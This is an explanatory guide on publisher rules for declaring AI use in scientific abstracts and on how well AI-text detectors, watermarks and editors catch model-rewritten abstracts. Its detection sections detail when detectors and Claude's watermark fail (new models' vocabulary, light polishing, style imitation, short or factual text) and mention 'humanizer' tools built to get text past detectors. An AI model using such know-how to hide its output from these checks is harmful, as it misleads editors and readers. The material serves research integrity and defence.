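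AACR's meeting guidelines are hard to apply to an abstract that a model has paraphrased. They let authors use a model to "revise" their text without declaring it, but require a declaration if the model produces "new text". Most of the words in a paraphrase are new, but the content is the same. It is probably a revision, but a cautious author would add a sentence declaring it.

The words "our own draft" have to be true. If the physiologist had pasted in her published abstract from two years earlier, the statement would mislead readers even though it named the tool correctly. She would also have to cite the earlier paper, because declaring AI use doesn't disclose text recycling.

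#### An added beginning and end

Finally, she pastes in her corrected sentence and asks the chatbot to expand it into a short abstract:

> High blood pressure is a major cause of heart disease, and many patients struggle to keep taking medication. In this observational study of 212 adults, daily beetroot juice was associated with systolic pressure about 4 mmHg lower at eight weeks, which may reflect higher nitrate intake. These findings support trials of beetroot juice in people with hypertension.

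The chatbot has left her sentence exactly as it was. A count of changed words in that sentence would give zero, yet this version needs the fullest declaration of the three, because the model supplied a claim about patients and a recommendation for research. Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, which is undated, asks authors to specify which elements of the work AI generated. A statement could do it like this:

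> We used Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) on 9 November 2026 to expand our draft of the abstract. It drafted the opening sentence on blood pressure and the closing sentence on future trials. We checked both sentences against the literature and our results, and take full responsibility for the text.

Every rule in the table would call for a declaration here. In an AACR meeting abstract, the declaration has to fit in one sentence and presumably counts toward the abstract body's 3,100-character limit. "Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the first and last sentences; the authors checked them" takes fewer than 80 characters. AACR allows no changes after submission, so an author who forgets the declaration can't add it later.

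Some policies limit what AI may do even when authors disclose its use. The Society for Vascular Surgery's rule appears to forbid this version of the abstract, since the model did more than improve readability and language. A draft policy at *Integrative and Comparative Biology*, still awaiting approval in 2026, would let AI draft text but reserve scientific insights, interpretation and conclusions for the authors. Under that policy, the opening sentence would be acceptable with a declaration, but the call for trials only if the physiologist had reached that conclusion herself, which nobody else can easily check.

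### Before pasting in the draft

An author may generally show her own unpublished abstract to anyone she and her co-authors choose, but she should find out what the chatbot's operator does with it. Elsevier requires authors to check that the operator keeps their manuscript confidential and takes only the rights needed to provide the service, which must not include the right to train its model on the text. Authors must also check that the terms don't restrict how they use the output, since this could interfere with publication.

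Elsevier's advice to reviewers defines a private tool as one that doesn't retain, share, reuse or learn from what people enter. This test is useful for authors too. Paid and institutional versions are more likely to pass it than free ones, but the user still has to check.

Springer Nature's wording may be broader than the publisher intended. One of its core principles for all roles is that manuscripts "must not be shared with unsecured or public AI systems". Taken literally, this would forbid an author from pasting her own abstract into a free chatbot, though the list of authors' responsibilities doesn't repeat the rule. On the companion page, Springer Nature also tells users to keep copyright-protected material out of their prompts. That could include the physiologist's own earlier abstract, if she signed the copyright over to a publisher.

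Abstracts of unpublished results can be under embargo too. AACR tells authors in its *Spotlight on Clinical Trials* to keep abstracts confidential until it makes them public, on 2 April for most clinical trial abstracts at its 2027 meeting. A chatbot service that keeps the text is a poor choice for embargoed results, even though pasting an abstract into it doesn't publish it. Case reports need even more care because a few details can identify the patient.

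Editors and reviewers have less freedom than authors to use AI tools because the manuscript isn't theirs. ICMJE tells them not to upload it to an AI system that can't assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly permit it. Springer Nature notes that some AI-text detectors also keep uploaded text and train on it, so an editor who suspects AI use needs to check how a detector handles uploads before pasting in the abstract.

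### Checking for copied text

ICMJE expects authors to be able to say that their paper contains no plagiarism, including in any AI-generated text. An author who had a model polish or paraphrase her draft should check the original draft for copied sentences, since the rewriting may have disguised them.

Text added by a model needs a different check, because it may closely follow a source the model doesn't name. The physiologist can run a similarity check on the new opening and closing sentences to look for copied wording. She then needs a source for each factual claim that isn't common knowledge. If the journal doesn't allow references in abstracts, she can cite the source in the paper's introduction. It is common knowledge that high blood pressure causes heart disease, but the remark about patients and their medication needs evidence, and she should delete it if she has none.

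Elsevier also advises authors to record which tool and model they used, and suggests saving the prompts, outputs and tracked changes. ICB's draft policy would let the journal ask for prompts and outputs, and reject a paper if the authors can't supply the outputs. The author should also keep her original draft, because it is the only record of what she wrote herself.

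## Judging whether a model rewrote a particular abstract

An editor who receives the beetroot abstract has only the finished text. The editor may wonder whether the chatbot did more than the grammar check the physiologist declared or, if she declared nothing, whether she used one at all. An AI-text detector will give the editor a score within seconds. The best detectors now rarely flag human writing, and they catch nearly all text that a model composes from a plain request. They are much worse at catching rewritten abstracts, and the share they catch varies widely from one language model to the next.

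### How a trained detector works

Many detectors are classifiers that learn from examples. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, the paper by Nakajima and Mizuno, shows how to build one for abstracts:

1. The researchers took abstracts from before ChatGPT and had a language model rewrite each one.
2. They trained a small language model on the labelled pairs until it gave the rewrites higher scores than the originals. It could then score abstracts it had never seen.
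3. They scored thousands of other human-written abstracts and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them reached. The detector flags any abstract that scores at least that high.

That 1% is the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags. The miss rate is the share of AI-rewritten texts that it labels as human-written. Raising the detector's threshold lowers the false positive rate but lets more rewrites through. An editor therefore needs to know both rates, and a vendor that advertises only one "accuracy" figure hasn't provided them.

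Other detectors need no training examples. They measure how predictable each word is to a language model, on the theory that models favour likely words. Careful academic English can be predictable too, and some of these detectors flag much of it as machine-written.

### ChatGPT's first abstracts

*Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts with detectors* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023) describes a test run in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release. The researchers gave the chatbot the titles of 50 papers from five leading medical journals and had it write an abstract for each. They ran these and the 50 real abstracts through the GPT-2 Output Detector, a classifier that OpenAI had trained on text from a much older model. At the best threshold, the detector caught 86% of ChatGPT's abstracts and wrongly flagged 6% of the real ones. These figures slightly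 overstate its accuracy, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same 100 abstracts.

Four members of the team then judged the abstracts without knowing which were real. They correctly identified 34 of the 50 that ChatGPT wrote and wrongly flagged 7 of the 50 real ones. They found the task surprisingly hard and described the abstracts they suspected as vague and formulaic.

In the test by Gao and colleagues, ChatGPT had only a title to work from, so it had to compose the abstract and invent the results. Nakajima and Mizuno later tried the same OpenAI detector on rewritten abstracts, and it performed far worse. The two tests can be compared by the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues got 0.94, while the median across the 23 model versions that Nakajima and Mizuno tested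 was 0.55.

Human readers also seem to be getting worse at recognising AI-generated abstracts. In *Confidence without consensus?*, a more recent study of urology abstracts, clinicians correctly identified 49.3% of the AI-generated abstracts and mistook 37.6% of the human ones for AI. They identified only 40% of Claude's abstracts as AI-generated, hardly more than the share of human abstracts they misjudged.

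Editors can't rely on a chatbot to tell them whether it wrote an abstract. *Can ChatGPT Recognize Its Own Writing in Scientific Abstracts?* reports that ChatGPT-4.0 misjudged nearly half of 200 abstracts and answered inconsistently when asked again. Newer models may guess better, but they are still guessing, even when they sound confident.

### 4,000 abstracts and 23 model versions

Nakajima and Mizuno's October 2026 paper is the most thorough test of detectors on rewritten abstracts. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, with 1,000 each from the health, life, physical and social sciences. They then had 23 versions of language models rewrite them. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and were released between June 2023 and August 2026. No Claude or Gemini models were included.

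They trained each detector on 3,164 of the papers and tested it on 791 others, always with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%. What they varied was how up to date the detector was:

| Rewrites used to train the detector | Share of rewrites it caught |
|---|---|
| From the version it judges | Median 99.9% |
| From that version and the same company's earlier ones | Median 99.3% |
| Only from the company's earlier versions | At least 85.5% for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
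| Only from GPT-4, never updated | At most 0.6% for GPT-5 and every later OpenAI version |

The third row is the usual situation for a journal. An author can use a new model on the day it comes out, before anyone has collected its rewrites to train a detector.

Muse-Glimmer is a small model that Meta released in August 2026 for anyone to download. A detector trained on Meta's older models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4 Maverick, the version before Muse-Glimmer, so an editor who had just checked the detector would have had good reason to trust it. But even with a looser threshold that allowed a 5% false positive rate, detectors trained on earlier versions caught only 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's.

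A detector can work on models released long after the one it was trained on. One trained only on Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model from September 2024, caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later. But a detector trained on newer models can miss rewrites by older ones. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions in the study caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. This matters to an editor investigating a paper from 2023, when GPT-4 was new.

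A detector trained on text from one company's model can sometimes catch rewrites by another company's model. One trained on output from a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, which was released at about the same time.

### Why some releases defeat a detector

The likeliest explanation is vocabulary. If two models favour the same words, a detector trained on one should recognise the other.

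To test this, Nakajima and Mizuno counted how often each word appeared in each version's rewrites, then compared the versions in pairs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Call the two sets of word frequencies P and Q, and their average M. The divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M),

where D(P‖M) adds up, over all words, the frequency of the word in P times the base-2 logarithm of its frequency in P divided by its frequency in M. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the versions share no words.

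For example, suppose two models use only the words "show" and "reveal", and one writes "show" three times out of four while the other writes it once out of four. On average, they use each word half the time, so D is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or about 0.19, for each model. The divergence is therefore also about 0.19.

Across all 253 pairs of versions, detection tended to be worse when the divergence was larger (a rank correlation of −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). The correlation was still −0.80 after the researchers controlled for the time between releases, the company and the length of the rewrites. The detectors failed on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their closest predecessors.

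A correlation can't establish that vocabulary is the cause. But the researchers also built a simpler detector that relies almost entirely on vocabulary, since it only considers which words occur in each sentence. It failed at the same two releases, catching 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

When a new model comes out, a publisher could have it rewrite a sample of old abstracts and compare the word frequencies with those in earlier models' rewrites. A big shift would be a reason to retest the detector before relying on it.

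### Screening 1,000 abstracts

A journal with rewrites from all 23 versions could use them in two ways. A combined screen runs a separate detector for each version and flags an abstract if any of them does. A pooled detector is a single classifier trained on rewrites from all the versions.

The combined screen caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but it wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Each of its detectors had a false positive rate of 1%, but they made many of their mistakes on different abstracts. If the mistakes had been independent, the screen would have wrongly flagged about 21%. The pooled detector wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of that model's rewrites.

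If Muse-Glimmer rewrote 500 of 1,000 submitted abstracts and people wrote the rest unaided, the combined screen would catch 493 of the rewritten abstracts (98.6%) and wrongly flag about 60 of the others (11.9%). If Muse-Glimmer rewrote only 100 of the 1,000, the screen would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 107 of the 900 written by people.

| Screen | 500 rewritten: caught | 500 rewritten: wrongly flagged | 100 rewritten: caught | 100 rewritten: wrongly flagged |
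|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 493 | 60 | 99 | 107 |
| Pooled | 331 | 4 | 66 | 7 |
| Combined, with a stricter threshold | 418 | 6 | 84 | 10 |

When 500 of the abstracts are rewritten, 89% of the combined screen's flags are correct, but when only 100 are, that falls to 48%, even though the software is the same. Most of its flags are wrong when fewer than about 11% of the abstracts are rewritten. An editor therefore can't judge how likely a flag is to be correct without some idea of how common rewriting is among the journal's submissions.

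The last row of the table shows how the combined screen did after Nakajima and Mizuno tried to fix it by setting one threshold for the whole screen. This cut its false positive rate to 1.1% but raised the share of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites that it missed to 16.4%. It is probably the best of the three options for most journals, if they can maintain 23 detectors.

Muse-Glimmer is the worst case. Across all 23 versions, the pooled detector missed a median of only 2.8% of rewrites. But these figures assume that the journal already has Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Before the researchers added those rewrites, the pooled detector missed more than half of them, and the combined screen missed 17.8%.

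### What a commercial detector caught

Few journals will train their own detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, a commercial detector that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS used on some of its submissions in 2026. They sent it 5,000 of the human-written PNAS abstracts and 400 rewrites by each model version.

Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts, or 0.02%. But it labelled many rewrites "fully human-written", from 6.5% of GPT-5's to 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. In the example with 100 Muse-Glimmer rewrites among 1,000 abstracts, it would catch about 20 of the rewrites and probably flag none of the human abstracts. A flag from Pangram is therefore strong evidence that a model was involved, but a clean result is only weak evidence that none was.

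Detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier models had failed on GPT-5's text, but Pangram detected it more often than any other version's. Presumably the company had trained on GPT-5's text by then. It can't have trained this May 2026 release on text from Muse-Glimmer, which came out that August. Across all 23 versions, however, newer models were not significantly harder for Pangram to detect.

The company's own figures are much better. Its model card, *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), reports a false positive rate of 0.02% on academic writing, the same as Nakajima and Mizuno found, and a miss rate of 0.00% on 48,443 AI-generated academic texts.

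Independent tests support the 0.00% too, as long as the model writes from a simple request. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 AI-generated texts, including research abstracts, and both Pangram and its competitor GPTZero caught every one. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on scientific passages of about 500 words. It had three leading models write some passages from a basic prompt, and others after reading five samples of a particular scientist's work with instructions to imitate the style:

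| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Basic prompt: missed | Style imitation: missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 165 | 0 of 99 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 165 | 1 of 99 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 1 of 165 | 0 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, so the last column slightly understates how well Pangram and GPTZero did. Still, the detectors did far worse when the model had a scientist's own prose to follow. A model rewriting an abstract also has the author's prose to follow, which may partly explain why rewrites are hard to detect.

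A vendor's figures also go out of date. When Pangram released version 3.3 in May 2026, it acknowledged that its detector had recently been mistaking some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models for human writing. It retired version 3.3 on 30 September. According to The Decoder, the company says Pangram 4 makes one mistake per 24,000 documents. In an outside test for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages that the researchers had good reason to think were human-written. That is close to the company's claim, but neither figure measures how many rewritten abstracts Pangram 4 would miss.

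Free detectors are much less reliable. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief from an economics institute at the University of Chicago, reports that open-source tools mistook up to 78% of human text for AI writing. Nakajima and Mizuno tested four publicly available detectors with the threshold set for 1% false positives, and each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by every model version.

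Even the commercial detectors in the Chicago study lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. An abstract is usually longer than that, but an editor who pastes in only the sentence that looks odd, such as the 28-word beetroot sentence, risks an unreliable result.

### Whose abstracts get the wrong verdict

A detector's false positive rate can be much higher for some authors than its average. The usual worry is about people who write in a second language, and it dates from a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues found that detectors flagged non-native writers' English more often. Those writers may also have differed in their topics and training, so it was hard to say how much of the gap came from language.

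Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, got round this by comparing manuscripts with themselves. Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers, supplied 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, each in two versions, before and after a native speaker had edited it. The company let its editors use AI only to catch mechanical errors. The researchers ran both versions through 13 publicly available detectors at their default settings. Here are five of the results for manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all from before ChatGPT:

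| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A detector that flags every manuscript has a useless threshold. The detectors in the middle rows are more worrying because they might look reasonable to an editor who tried a few examples. Professional editing made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag a manuscript and MAGE less likely to. The more the editing changed a manuscript, the more its scores tended to move.

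Binoculars looks like the fairest tool in the table, possibly only because it flags very little. Even when Nakajima and Mizuno gave it a looser threshold, it detected a median of only 2.5% of their rewrites.

Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers, so they couldn't measure the gap between the two groups. They also didn't test any commercial detectors, for which the available figures come mainly from the vendors. Masrour and colleagues report no false positives for Pangram on the 91 essays by non-native speakers that Liang's team had used. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a detector that wrongly flags 3% of such essays would still make no mistakes on 91 of them about one time in sixteen. According to the model card, vendors can also easily train on public benchmarks. The card lists a false positive rate of 0.17% for academic writing put through Google Translate,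 against 0.02% for academic writing in English, but the higher figure comes from a single mistake in 600 translated texts.

The rate of misses also varies by field. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram classified nearly half of the rewritten health-science abstracts as human (45.2%), compared with about a third of those from the life sciences (33.4%) and physical sciences (31.4%) and about a quarter of those from the social sciences (26.5%). The health figure is the least certain because it comes from only 40 papers, each rewritten by all 23 versions. If the pattern holds, a sociologist who breaks a journal's rule is more likely to be caught than a physician who does the same.

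### Polish or paraphrase?

Even a correct flag may not tell an editor whether the rewriting broke the journal's rules. Most journals allow polishing, and some require a declaration only when the rewriting is substantial. To apply such a rule, an editor needs to know how much the abstract differs from the author's draft, but the detector is given only the final version.

Some detectors try to estimate the distance anyway. Pangram had language models edit human texts by varying amounts and measured how much each text had changed on a scale from 0 to 1. It then trained its detector to predict that number from the edited text alone. Version 3.3 labels text scoring up to 0.25 as human, the next two bands as lightly and moderately AI-assisted, and text scoring 0.75 or above as AI. Pangram chose these cut-offs itself, and they are not based on what Elsevier means by "substantive" or Springer Nature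 by "extensive".

The best test of how this works under a rule that permits polishing used peer reviews. Some conferences let reviewers polish their reviews with a language model but forbid them to have it write the content. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took reviews from 2017 and earlier and had five models improve the grammar, flow and clarity. The models saw only the review, and the prompts told them to preserve its structure, meaning and technical content. The researchers also discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. All the remaining reviews complied with the rule, and these are the labels they got:

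| Detector | "AI" | "Mixed" | "Human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 3.1% | 22.2% | 74.7% |
| GPTZero | 3.4% | 86.1% | 10.5% |

Pangram and GPTZero label permitted polishes "AI" at similar rates, but most of their other results differ. If their results on reviews carry over to abstracts, a journal that allows polishing and punishes only authors whose abstracts are labelled "AI" would wrongly accuse about 3 in 100 authors who polish. A journal that bans AI altogether would miss three-quarters of polished abstracts with Pangram and about a tenth with GPTZero.

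An author's risk of getting an "AI" label also depends on which chatbot she uses. Pangram labeled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", and 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. For GPTZero, the figures were 1.3% and 9.2%.

The wording of the request matters more. When prompts didn't tell the model to preserve the content, or gave it a generous word limit, it sometimes added points that the reviewer had never made, and Pangram labelled about 20% of the results "AI". A flag on a "polished" text may therefore mean that the model did more than the author realises. When the model was given the paper and a reviewer's main points to expand, Pangram labelled 92.6% of the results "AI", although a person had supplied the judgements.

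Some writers run a polished text through a "humanizer", a tool that rewords AI text to get it past detectors, but this can backfire. When Saha and colleagues put polished reviews through one, the share that GPTZero labelled "AI" rose from 3.0% to 65.6%. People who had followed the rule would have been much less likely to be flagged if they had left their text alone.

These reviews averaged about 350 words and were less formal than most abstracts, so the exact percentages may not apply to abstracts, but Nakajima and Mizuno found a similar pattern there. In a smaller version of their experiment, using 500 abstracts, detectors trained on the version they judged caught a median of 97.3% of rewrites made with the usual procedure, which rebuilt the abstract from bullet points. They caught 88.1% when the request was "Rewrite this paragraph in an academic language" and 75.9% when it was "Improve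 the clarity and coherence of my writing". Rewrites from lighter requests were harder to detect, but most were still flagged. Either kind of request can therefore produce a flag or a clean result.

Treating the "mixed" label as proof of AI use also increases false positives. Pangram says that when it introduced its four labels, its detector labeled 1 in 15,000 human essays fully AI-generated but 1 in 700 lightly assisted. Counting every label other than "human" as a violation would have raised the false positive rate about 25 times. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a similar effect in essays written before ChatGPT. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" labels and accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold.

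People are no better at judging how much AI helped with a text. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, human raters correctly classified only 23% of the texts that AI had lightly edited and 30% of those it had heavily edited.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that a language model leaves in its output, so that anyone with a secret key can check for it instead of guessing from style. Anthropic began adding one to Claude's text in 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, such as "about" and "roughly", and normally a random number determines the choice. With the watermark, the key and the preceding few words determine it instead. One such choice proves nothing, but over a long text the choices match the key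 far more often than they would by chance.

Anthropic's watermark is hard to detect in an abstract, because abstracts are short and many of their words are numbers, technical terms and names that have no equally good alternative. Anthropic says that the watermark is weaker in both short and factual text, and that when Claude only checks grammar, it may choose too few of the words for the watermark to be detected. Heavy editing by the author or another model can also remove the watermark. A negative result does not show whether another company's model rewrote the abstract. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's marking efforts focused mainly on images and audio.

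Most editors can't check for the watermark yet. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, detection is in private preview for certain kinds of organisation, including regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational bodies. The list doesn't mention journals, though some might qualify.

A positive watermark test would be good evidence that Claude processed the text, but it can't distinguish an abstract that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. Translation leaves an especially strong watermark because the model picks every word. If a physiologist wrote her abstract in Portuguese and had Claude translate it, the result could therefore carry a stronger watermark than an abstract that a colleague had Claude paraphrase from someone else's work and then reworked by hand.

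## Deciding what to do about a suspected case

If a reviewer tells the editor that the beetroot abstract reads like a chatbot's work, and a detector also flags it, the editor still doesn't know whether the physiologist has broken a rule. Zhou and Soulière (2025), in *From Detection to Disclosure*, write that editors have no uniform, formal guidance on suspected but undeclared AI use. Zhou advises COPE and Soulière sits on its council, though both were giving their own views. They recommend treating these cases like other concerns where proof is lacking, such as a suspected undeclared conflict of interest.

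COPE does have guidance on several neighbouring problems, so the editor should start by working out which problem she has.

### Naming the rule

"AI wrote this" is not a charge that most journals can act on, because they allow at least some AI rewriting. The editor needs to name the rule that the authors may have broken, since each kind of breach calls for different evidence:

| Suspected breach | What would establish it | COPE guidance |
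|---|---|---|
| Undeclared AI use | The authors' own account, or drafts that show what changed | No standard procedure for the inquiry |
| Plagiarism | Another group's text or results | Flowcharts on plagiarism |
| Redundant publication | An earlier paper with the same findings | Flowcharts on duplicate publication |
| False content | A mismatch between the abstract and the paper, or between the paper and its data | Retraction guidelines, if the paper is already out |

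COPE has separate flowcharts for duplicate publication in submitted manuscripts and in published articles. A detector score is direct evidence only for the first row of the table.

### Looking for a source and checking the claims

The editor should next search for an earlier paper with the same content, using the rare terms and numbers that paraphrasing tends to leave unchanged. If she finds one with the same 212 adults and the same result, she no longer needs the detector. She can compare the two papers and follow the flowchart that applies.

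If she finds nothing, she should compare the abstract with the body of the paper, checking whether the results table gives 4 mmHg, whether the methods describe an observational study, and whether anything in the paper supports the explanation about nitrate. This takes a few minutes, and a wrong number needs correcting whether a person or a model wrote it.

Zhou and Soulière recommend treating a detector's result as a hint to check further. The other clues they list include fake references, suspect email addresses and manipulated images. An editor who does these checks before contacting anyone can also write a better letter, asking about a particular sentence instead of a general impression.

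### Asking the authors

Zhou and Soulière advise editors to query without accusing. The editor says in a neutral tone that features of the manuscript are consistent with AI assistance, and asks the authors to clarify whether they used any. A letter to the physiologist might read:

> Some features of your abstract are consistent with help from an AI tool, which we ask authors to declare under our policy. Did you use one, and if so, for what? If you have a draft from before any rewriting, could you please send it? Could you also tell us which table supports the figure of 4 mmHg?

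COPE offers its members template letters for writing to authors and universities about suspected breaches.

An earlier draft can show whether the model corrected a few small errors or replaced the whole text, which a detector can't. But a missing draft proves little, because many people overwrite their files. A draft supplied as a standalone file also proves little, because a chatbot can produce a clumsy "earlier version" in seconds. A dated version history from an online editor is harder to fake.

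The editor can also ask the authors to explain their paper. Nihar Shah, a co-editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), tried this in August 2026. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, describes how Shah picked ten submissions headed for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk. One paper's authors withdrew it, one author was too busy and another missed the appointment. In the other seven cases, Shah met the authors and asked about things like the problem they had studied, their notation and their claimed results. In three of those meetings the authors couldn't answer basic questions, and Shah rejected all ten papers.

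Shah had chosen papers that were already likely to fail, so these numbers don't show how typical authors would do. The method still has promise, because an author who can point to the table behind a claim in her abstract shows that she can take responsibility for it, which matters more than who chose the words. She can do this in writing if she finds spoken English difficult. According to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), the journal will ask some authors to take an automated interview before their submissions receive full review, starting in January 2027.

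Zhou and Soulière advise against rejecting a manuscript solely on suspicion of undeclared AI use, but they think an editor may reject it if the authors can't satisfy her concerns. Editors should be careful about doing so, because an author who used no AI can't prove it. An editor should normally drop the matter if the authors plainly deny using AI and answer questions about the study sensibly, but not if they don't reply or their answers contradict the paper.

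Some editors do not write to the authors about a suspected case. The political scientist Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes three recent requests to review papers that seemed largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required disclosure, and in each case the authors' statement was missing or incomplete. Munger told the editors, who replied that they would take no action but that Munger could raise the concern in a critical review. Munger had inferred AI use from the writing style, so the editors had reason not to reject the papers on that basis, but they could still have asked the authors about it.

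### The NeurIPS position papers

The chairs of the NeurIPS conference's Position Paper Track, which is for papers that argue for a view, set a much stricter rule for 2026. They required people to write the final paper substantially by themselves, using AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text". Authors could use AI in the underlying research. When they submitted, they had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

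On 2 June, NeurIPS (2026) announced that the chairs would desk-reject 178 of the 969 submissions (18.4%). They would reject another 123 (12.7%) unless the authors sent evidence of substantial human work.

The chairs had scored the papers with Pangram 3.3.2. The software divides a paper into windows, normally of 250 to 350 words, and flags each window to which it assigns a probability above 0.75 of containing AI-generated text. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that a model wrote every word. On the first run, 273 papers scored 100%, which the chairs found surprisingly high, so they tested the method in several ways:

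- **Papers from before ChatGPT.** They scored 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. None reached even 50%.
- **Smaller windows.** A short AI-written passage might be enough to get a long window flagged. When the chairs cut the windows to about 100 words, the share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Ten papers that ChatGPT had generated averaged 91%, though three of them scored below 90%. With 50-word windows, the same ten averaged only 62%, so the chairs chose 100 words.
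- **Permitted and forbidden uses.** They took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and tried 12 uses of GPT-5.5 on them, from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses, but did flag the clearly forbidden ones. It never flagged a passage in which the model had supplied 20% or less of the text.

The chairs then combined the scores with other information:

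| Score | Additional grounds | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Reject |
| At least 80% | An author had another desk rejection, or had submitted several solo papers with at least one above this score | 79 | Reject |
| At least 50% | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | 22 | Reject |
| 80% to just under 90% | None | 123 | Reject unless the authors send evidence |

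The second row presumably includes some papers that scored above 90%, since 12.7% of all submissions did.

Authors in the last row had until 15 June to send a link to a version history. They had to identify a version from before the AI edits, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work. The chairs said they might consider well-justified equivalents to a version history. No appeal was available for the other 178 papers under standard circumstances.

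#### Grounds for objecting

A rejected author could fairly object that the chairs validated the detector on the wrong texts. The 2022 FAccT papers are a good test of whether Pangram flags purely human writing, though finding no errors in 159 papers is still compatible with an error rate of almost 2%. But this rule allowed copy-editing, so the more important error is flagging a paper that a model only copy-edited. The chairs tested for that error on ten short passages, using one company's model. In the larger test by Saha and colleagues, Pangram labelled as "AI" about 3% of texts that a model had polished in permitted ways, and the rate varied by model.

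The chairs have a reasonable safeguard against wrong flags. They reject a paper only if the detector flags at least half of its passages, and usually at least 80%, so one wrong flag isn't enough. It is unclear how much this protects authors, because the errors may not be independent. If an author's style or favourite chatbot misleads the detector in one passage, it may well do so in the next.

The dependence on window size is also awkward. To their credit, the chairs chose a more lenient setting than the default. But the same papers got very different scores under the two settings, and a paper at 89% could appeal while one at 90% could not.

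The use of the score was also partly circular, because a desk rejection based on one paper's score could lower the threshold for a co-author's other paper. Worse, under the third row of the table, a truthful declaration of no AI use counted against authors if the detector wrongly flagged half of their paper, so they would have been safer falsely declaring some use.

#### The chairs' reasons

The chairs argued that AI-generated text is often slick but can depart from what its authors meant, so reviewers have to check it. They accepted that an author might verify every line and use AI only to rephrase human ideas. But readers can't tell such a paper from a careless one, and with so many apparent violations the chairs were unwilling to rely on declarations. They thought the research community shouldn't have to do the work of drawing finer distinctions, and they saw little benefit in AI prose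 in a paper whose whole point is its argument.

These are decent reasons for having the rule but weaker reasons for denying 178 papers the appeal that the chairs offered to 123. If the chairs had asked everyone for a version history, they would have had more dossiers to read, but also evidence about how the authors wrote each paper.

NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many of the 123 papers remained after the June deadline. But *An analysis of AI-generated content*, a later study of another set of submissions, uses the same detector and thresholds. It cautions that Pangram measures writing style, which doesn't directly show whether researchers used AI elsewhere in their work.

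A journal shouldn't copy these thresholds for abstracts. A 200-word abstract fills only two windows of 100 words, so its score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Chatbot phrases in published papers

Authors sometimes leave much plainer evidence than a detector score. When Retraction Watch covered the problem in 2023, a reader responded by quoting the abstract of a conference paper on controlling a computer with hand gestures. The abstract ended with "regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT.

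In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) analysed the first 500 such papers in the Academ-AI collection. Glynn found most of them by searching Google Scholar for typical chatbot phrases, then read each result to rule out innocent uses. Nearly half of the papers (49.0%) referred to the date of a model's last update, 31.8% contained some form of "Certainly, here is", and 11.6% contained the button label. Major publishers had published about a fifth of them.

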